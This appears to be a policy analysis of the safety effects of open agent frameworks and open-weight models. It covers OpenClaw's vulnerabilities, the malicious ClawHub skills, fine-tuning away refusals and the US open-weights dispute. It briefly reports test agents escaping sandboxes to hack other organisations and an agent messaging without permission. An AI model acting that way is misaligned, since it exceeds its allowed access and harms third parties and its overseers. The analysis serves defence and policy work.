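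These views conflict less than they seem to, because a laboratory could have an Automated Coder in 2028 while most firms were still learning to use the agents of 2026. Ready-made frameworks have little influence on either date in the forecasters' calculations. They are most likely to matter in the years between access and ordinary use. A framework that cut a five-year lag by a tenth would save six months, three times as much as the early harness in the worked example.

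## What does the spread change for safety, and who can act on it?

If ready-made software gives people autonomous agents sooner, careless and malicious people will get them sooner too. A company that sells a closed agent can monitor how customers use it, quickly tighten its limits and close accounts. Nobody has those powers over a model and harness that people run on their own machines.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

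A model's maker cannot recall the weights once thousands of people have copied them, and it gets no record of what they ask the model to do. The model's safeguards may not last either. Makers train models to refuse requests such as writing a computer virus, but anyone who has the weights can train the model further on examples of obedient answers until it stops refusing. Closed services often add a separate classifier that screens requests, but people who run a downloaded model can leave that out.

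How much control developers lose depends on which layers of an agent are open. If someone runs OpenClaw on a hosted Claude model, Anthropic can still refuse a request or suspend the account. The developer of a downloaded model can do neither. The maintainers of an open harness can publish a fix, but each user has to install it.

Responsibility also becomes harder to assign. Suppose a person rents Kimi K3 from a hosting company, connects it to OpenClaw and installs a skill that secretly copies saved passwords. Moonshot trained the model but doesn't know this user exists. OpenClaw's developers let the agent read files, the skill's author used a new account to stay anonymous, the host processed the text without looking at it, and the user chose the skill. Several of them could have prevented the theft, and each can blame another. With Claude Duet, one company chooses the model, writes the harness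 and decides what needs approval, so a customer at least knows whom to complain to.

An agent with one owner can still be unsafe. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed cases of models escaping secure test environments and hacking other organisations. The companies could stop those agents, but only after noticing them. Most other sellers in the AI Agent Index publish less about safety than these two do.

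### OpenClaw's security record

OpenClaw's problems are unusually well documented because its code is public and many researchers looked for faults. UN University describes a flaw, disclosed in January 2026, that let a website steal a user's access credentials and run commands on their computer after one click on a malicious link. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) reports 470 security advisories filed against the project between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit. Another 150 arrived in the next two weeks, while the developers were still merging the first fixes.

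Given that total, anyone who left an OpenClaw installation alone for a month was probably missing dozens of fixes. The total doesn't prove that OpenClaw's code is worse than other agents', because researchers find more faults where they look harder. Many of the advisories concerned the Gateway, the program that links the chat apps, tools and model, so an attacker who takes it over can reach all of them.

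The Gateway should normally accept connections only from the owner's computer, but many owners exposed it to the whole internet, through a faulty setup or on purpose. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* reports that the firm found more than 40,000 exposed installations in its first 24 hours of scanning. Such counts usually fall after the first scan as owners fix their settings, but this one rose because new users arrived faster than existing ones made fixes.

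Estimates of how many installations are vulnerable vary widely. SecurityScorecard classed 35.4% of the installations as vulnerable, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* gives 63% and cites the same firm. The firm updates its public dashboard every 15 minutes, so the two percentages may come from different days. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, repeats reports from late March that more than 500,000 installations faced the internet and that attackers could directly take over at least 15,000 of them by known methods. None of these numbers measures how many owners were attacked. SecurityScorecard linked 549 installations to earlier breaches but did not establish that OpenClaw caused them.

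Criminals also used ClawHub, the public registry where people share skills for OpenClaw. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, which the firm Koi Security disclosed on 1 February. Within days, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated the download counts. The skills installed programs that stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets. To publish a skill, an attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old.

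Many of the reported weaknesses are ordinary failures of computer security. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classifies 35.3% of them as access problems, such as weak logins and agents that exceed their permissions. Another 18.4% are exposure problems, and 16.7% are injection problems, which include prompt injection. One user who connected the agent to Discord and Telegram complained that it began sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

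In March 2026, according to UN University, the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw at state agencies and state-owned companies, citing security. At about the same time, local governments in Shenzhen and other manufacturing centres drafted measures to build industries around it. The two policies can coexist because a government can decide what runs on its own computers without stopping others from downloading the software.

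### The dispute over open weights

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 made open weights a political issue in Washington. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, said the government had evidence that Moonshot had improperly distilled American models to build K3. Shepard and Eastland report in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese companies that improperly distill American models. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open models.

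On 24 July Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared an open letter against such restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) contains the letter and its signatories, which had grown to more than 270 companies and organisations by 3 August. They include Meta, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, as well as LangChain, Nous Research and OpenClaw.

The signatories accept that developers lose control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They still think a prohibition would be a mistake. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine. If everyone relied on a few closed systems, one failure could affect many people.

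Anthropic was the only leading laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply published on 27 July, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban and called open models without dangerous abilities "a public good". He thinks a ban would not address the two dangers that worry him most. An authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and never release it. People who want to carry out a cyberattack or biological attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so a ban that applies to such businesses would not stop them.

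Amodei asks instead for tighter controls on chips, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The main disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei's example is biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence takes years to manufacture and distribute. The signatories' main example is cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. Both examples are plausible because software fixes, unlike vaccines, can be copied instantly.

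OpenClaw's record only partly supports the signatories. Outsiders found hundreds of faults within weeks because they could read the code, but the number of exposed installations kept growing. A published fix protects only the people who install it. This evidence comes from an open harness, and a fault in a model's training is probably harder to fix.

Both sides also have money at stake. Closed laboratories lose customers to cheaper open models, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned of "regulatory capture", in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning officials about powerful open models. A few days later OpenAI joined an expanded list of the letter's signatories, which Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay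 available* (2026) mentions, but The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open weight risk stance* reports claims that it was still lobbying against open weights. Among supporters of open models, Nvidia sells the processors the models run on, and many signatories sell hosting for them.

At a closed meeting on 4 August, the White House told the leading laboratories that its new safety tests would not cover Chinese open models, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times. Xinhua, China's state news agency, cites American press reports that the exemption also covers American open models. The framework covers only closed American models with the most advanced cyberattack abilities, and submitting them is voluntary. Open models might have to undergo review later if their abilities jump. Mozilla says that Washington debated a ban over the summer and decided against it.

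### Tests before release

Trump's June executive order allows the government to examine certain models in the 30 days before release. If open models match a closed one three to seven months after it comes out, officials have at most about four to eight months from when they first examine the closed model until a similar one arrives that nobody had to submit. They can use that time to warn software companies about the flaws such a model can find, but testing closed models cannot keep the ability from spreading.

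The open model itself would need to be tested before publication, since nobody can withdraw the weights after a bad result. This is the strongest reason for Amodei's proposal to test open and closed models alike. He concedes that testing would work only if it were global and included China. A purely American rule would mostly bind companies such as Meta and Nvidia, whose open models already trail the best Chinese ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models*, also prefers rules based on capability rather than openness. It warns that limits on access may favour large companies without stopping sophisticated attackers.

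Sean Cairncross, the US national cyber director, rejects mandatory rules because he thinks they would be out of date within 48 hours. That objection is reasonable for a fixed list of forbidden abilities but weaker for a requirement to test models, because the tests can change with each model.

Other policies act on the lag. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on Chinese developers' rental of restricted chips through overseas data centres. If such controls slow Chinese laboratories, everyone else will have a longer warning period.

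Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, argues that holding China back has not worked as hoped. He supports a November congressional report that recommends public computing and government purchases for American open models. The report also recommends a legal way to train these models on the leading closed ones, which would deliberately shorten the lag between them. Uren finds the report vague about the security risks of the Chinese models that American firms already use.

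The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a bargain that would let policy partly determine how far open models lag closed ones. Closed laboratories would get antitrust protection to cooperate against distillation and other threats. In return, they would release capable open versions of their models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations. Congress has taken up a milder idea, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would promote American open models and require regular public warnings about open models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, from the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, calls this a double standard.

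### European and American law

According to TechCentral.ie, Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties, unless they pose systemic risk. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and require assessments before release.

The exemption may cover only one of Meta's two open models. Muse Glimmer has a standard open-source licence, Apache 2.0, while Muse Spark Open has only open weights.

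The exemption will probably matter less for the best open models. Within months, they gain abilities that only the leading closed models had, so regulators must either withdraw the exemption from more of them or raise the threshold for systemic risk. The Commission's power also depends on a company having business in Europe, and fines cannot remove copies that people already have.

American rules are still in draft. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bill for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained the most powerful models. These developers would have to publish safety plans and hire independent auditors, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those thresholds would exclude OpenClaw's foundation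 and most other harness authors.

The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which would put the lightest duties on companies that only use other firms' AI tools (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 1 December, Lau and colleagues cited a report that Trahan was reworking the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. By then, six months had passed since the first draft. By most estimates, that is long enough for an open model to match the leading closed model from June.

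Standards for agents can last longer than rules about particular models, because a requirement to ask before paying or to log every action suits next year's model as well as this year's. The June draft would have given $300 million over three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department office that works voluntarily with the big laboratories. That office could write such standards, but the ones developers widely use now come from industry, and MCP only recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call. Users of an open harness can also delete any check, so a standard mainly influences firms whose customers demand it.

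### App and skill stores

App stores can review an agent's companion phone app, but users can install OpenClaw's main program on a computer without going through a store. The skill registry has more influence because many users get their skills there.

Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that ClawHub grew from 33,399 to 65,175 listings in the 91 days to 22 June 2026. Nearly 78% had no stars and no comments, yet 85% of the readable skills mentioned at least one sensitive ability, such as running commands or using the network. People created more than 41,000 of these listings in March and April alone, or about 680 a day. Reviewing each one for ten minutes would take more than 110 hours a day, or 14 people working eight-hour days without a break, while OpenClaw's whole team had ten people in the autumn.

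ClawHub therefore relies on automated scanners, which often disagree. Of the 61,990 listings that all three of its scanners covered, 23,702 were flagged by at least one scanner and passed by another. Xiong and Zhang had two annotators judge 180 skills and weighted the results to represent a pool of 276. The best scanner caught 61% of the skills that the annotators thought deserved a closer look, and the worst caught 22%. Those skills were not necessarily malicious, and the pool was too selective to represent the registry. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites a larger study of 67,453 submissions, in which more than 80% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of the three scanners.

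A registry could verify publishers' identities and send the riskiest skills to human reviewers first. These checks would have made ClawHavoc slower and more expensive. The capability lag barely affects how long the checks stay useful, because a skill that steals passwords is dangerous whichever model reads it. But a skill is a folder of files, so people can also share it by email or chat, where the registry can't check it.

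### Cloud hosts

The largest open models need servers that few people own, so users usually reach them through a hosting company. That company can check who its customers are, look for signs of attacks in their requests and block customers, much as the developer of a closed model can. Meta's Muse Spark Open, for instance, is available through Google's and Amazon's clouds and from the Dutch company Nebius.

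However, according to the Manhattan Institute, any company with servers can offer a public model, and competition among hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. A host that spends money on monitoring has to charge more or earn less, and abusive customers can move to a laxer host. Unless governments impose the same duties on all hosts, the strictest will tend to lose business.

Hosts also lose influence over a given ability as smaller models catch up. Estimates put models that run on a single gaming card six months to about two years behind the best closed ones. After that, someone with a good home computer can do the same work without a host. Hosts could have a more lasting effect by blocking outside connections by default and warning customers who allow them, since careless cloud installations account for some of the exposed Gateways.

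### Websites

Websites can control what an agent does to them even if nobody controls the agent. Cryptographic signatures like ChatGPT Agent's let a site recognise an agent that identifies itself. Signatures don't expose an agent disguised as an ordinary browser, and anyone can alter an open harness to create that disguise. A site can still ask unsigned visitors for more proof.

CAPTCHAs will not stop agents for long, since GPT-6 Astra has already solved one and open models may do the same within months. Spending limits, confirmation by phone and delays on large transfers will last longer, because they restrict what an account can do no matter who or what is using it.

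### Firms that run agents

Firms can also protect themselves without waiting for a regulator. According to its evidence for the congressional report that Uren discusses, the delivery company DoorDash checks the files of Chinese open models against a digital fingerprint, accepts only secure file formats, and treats everything the models produce or propose to do as untrusted. SecurityScorecard advises firms to run agents in isolated environments and give them as little access as possible. These precautions apply equally to closed models, and limiting access matters more when the model is stronger.
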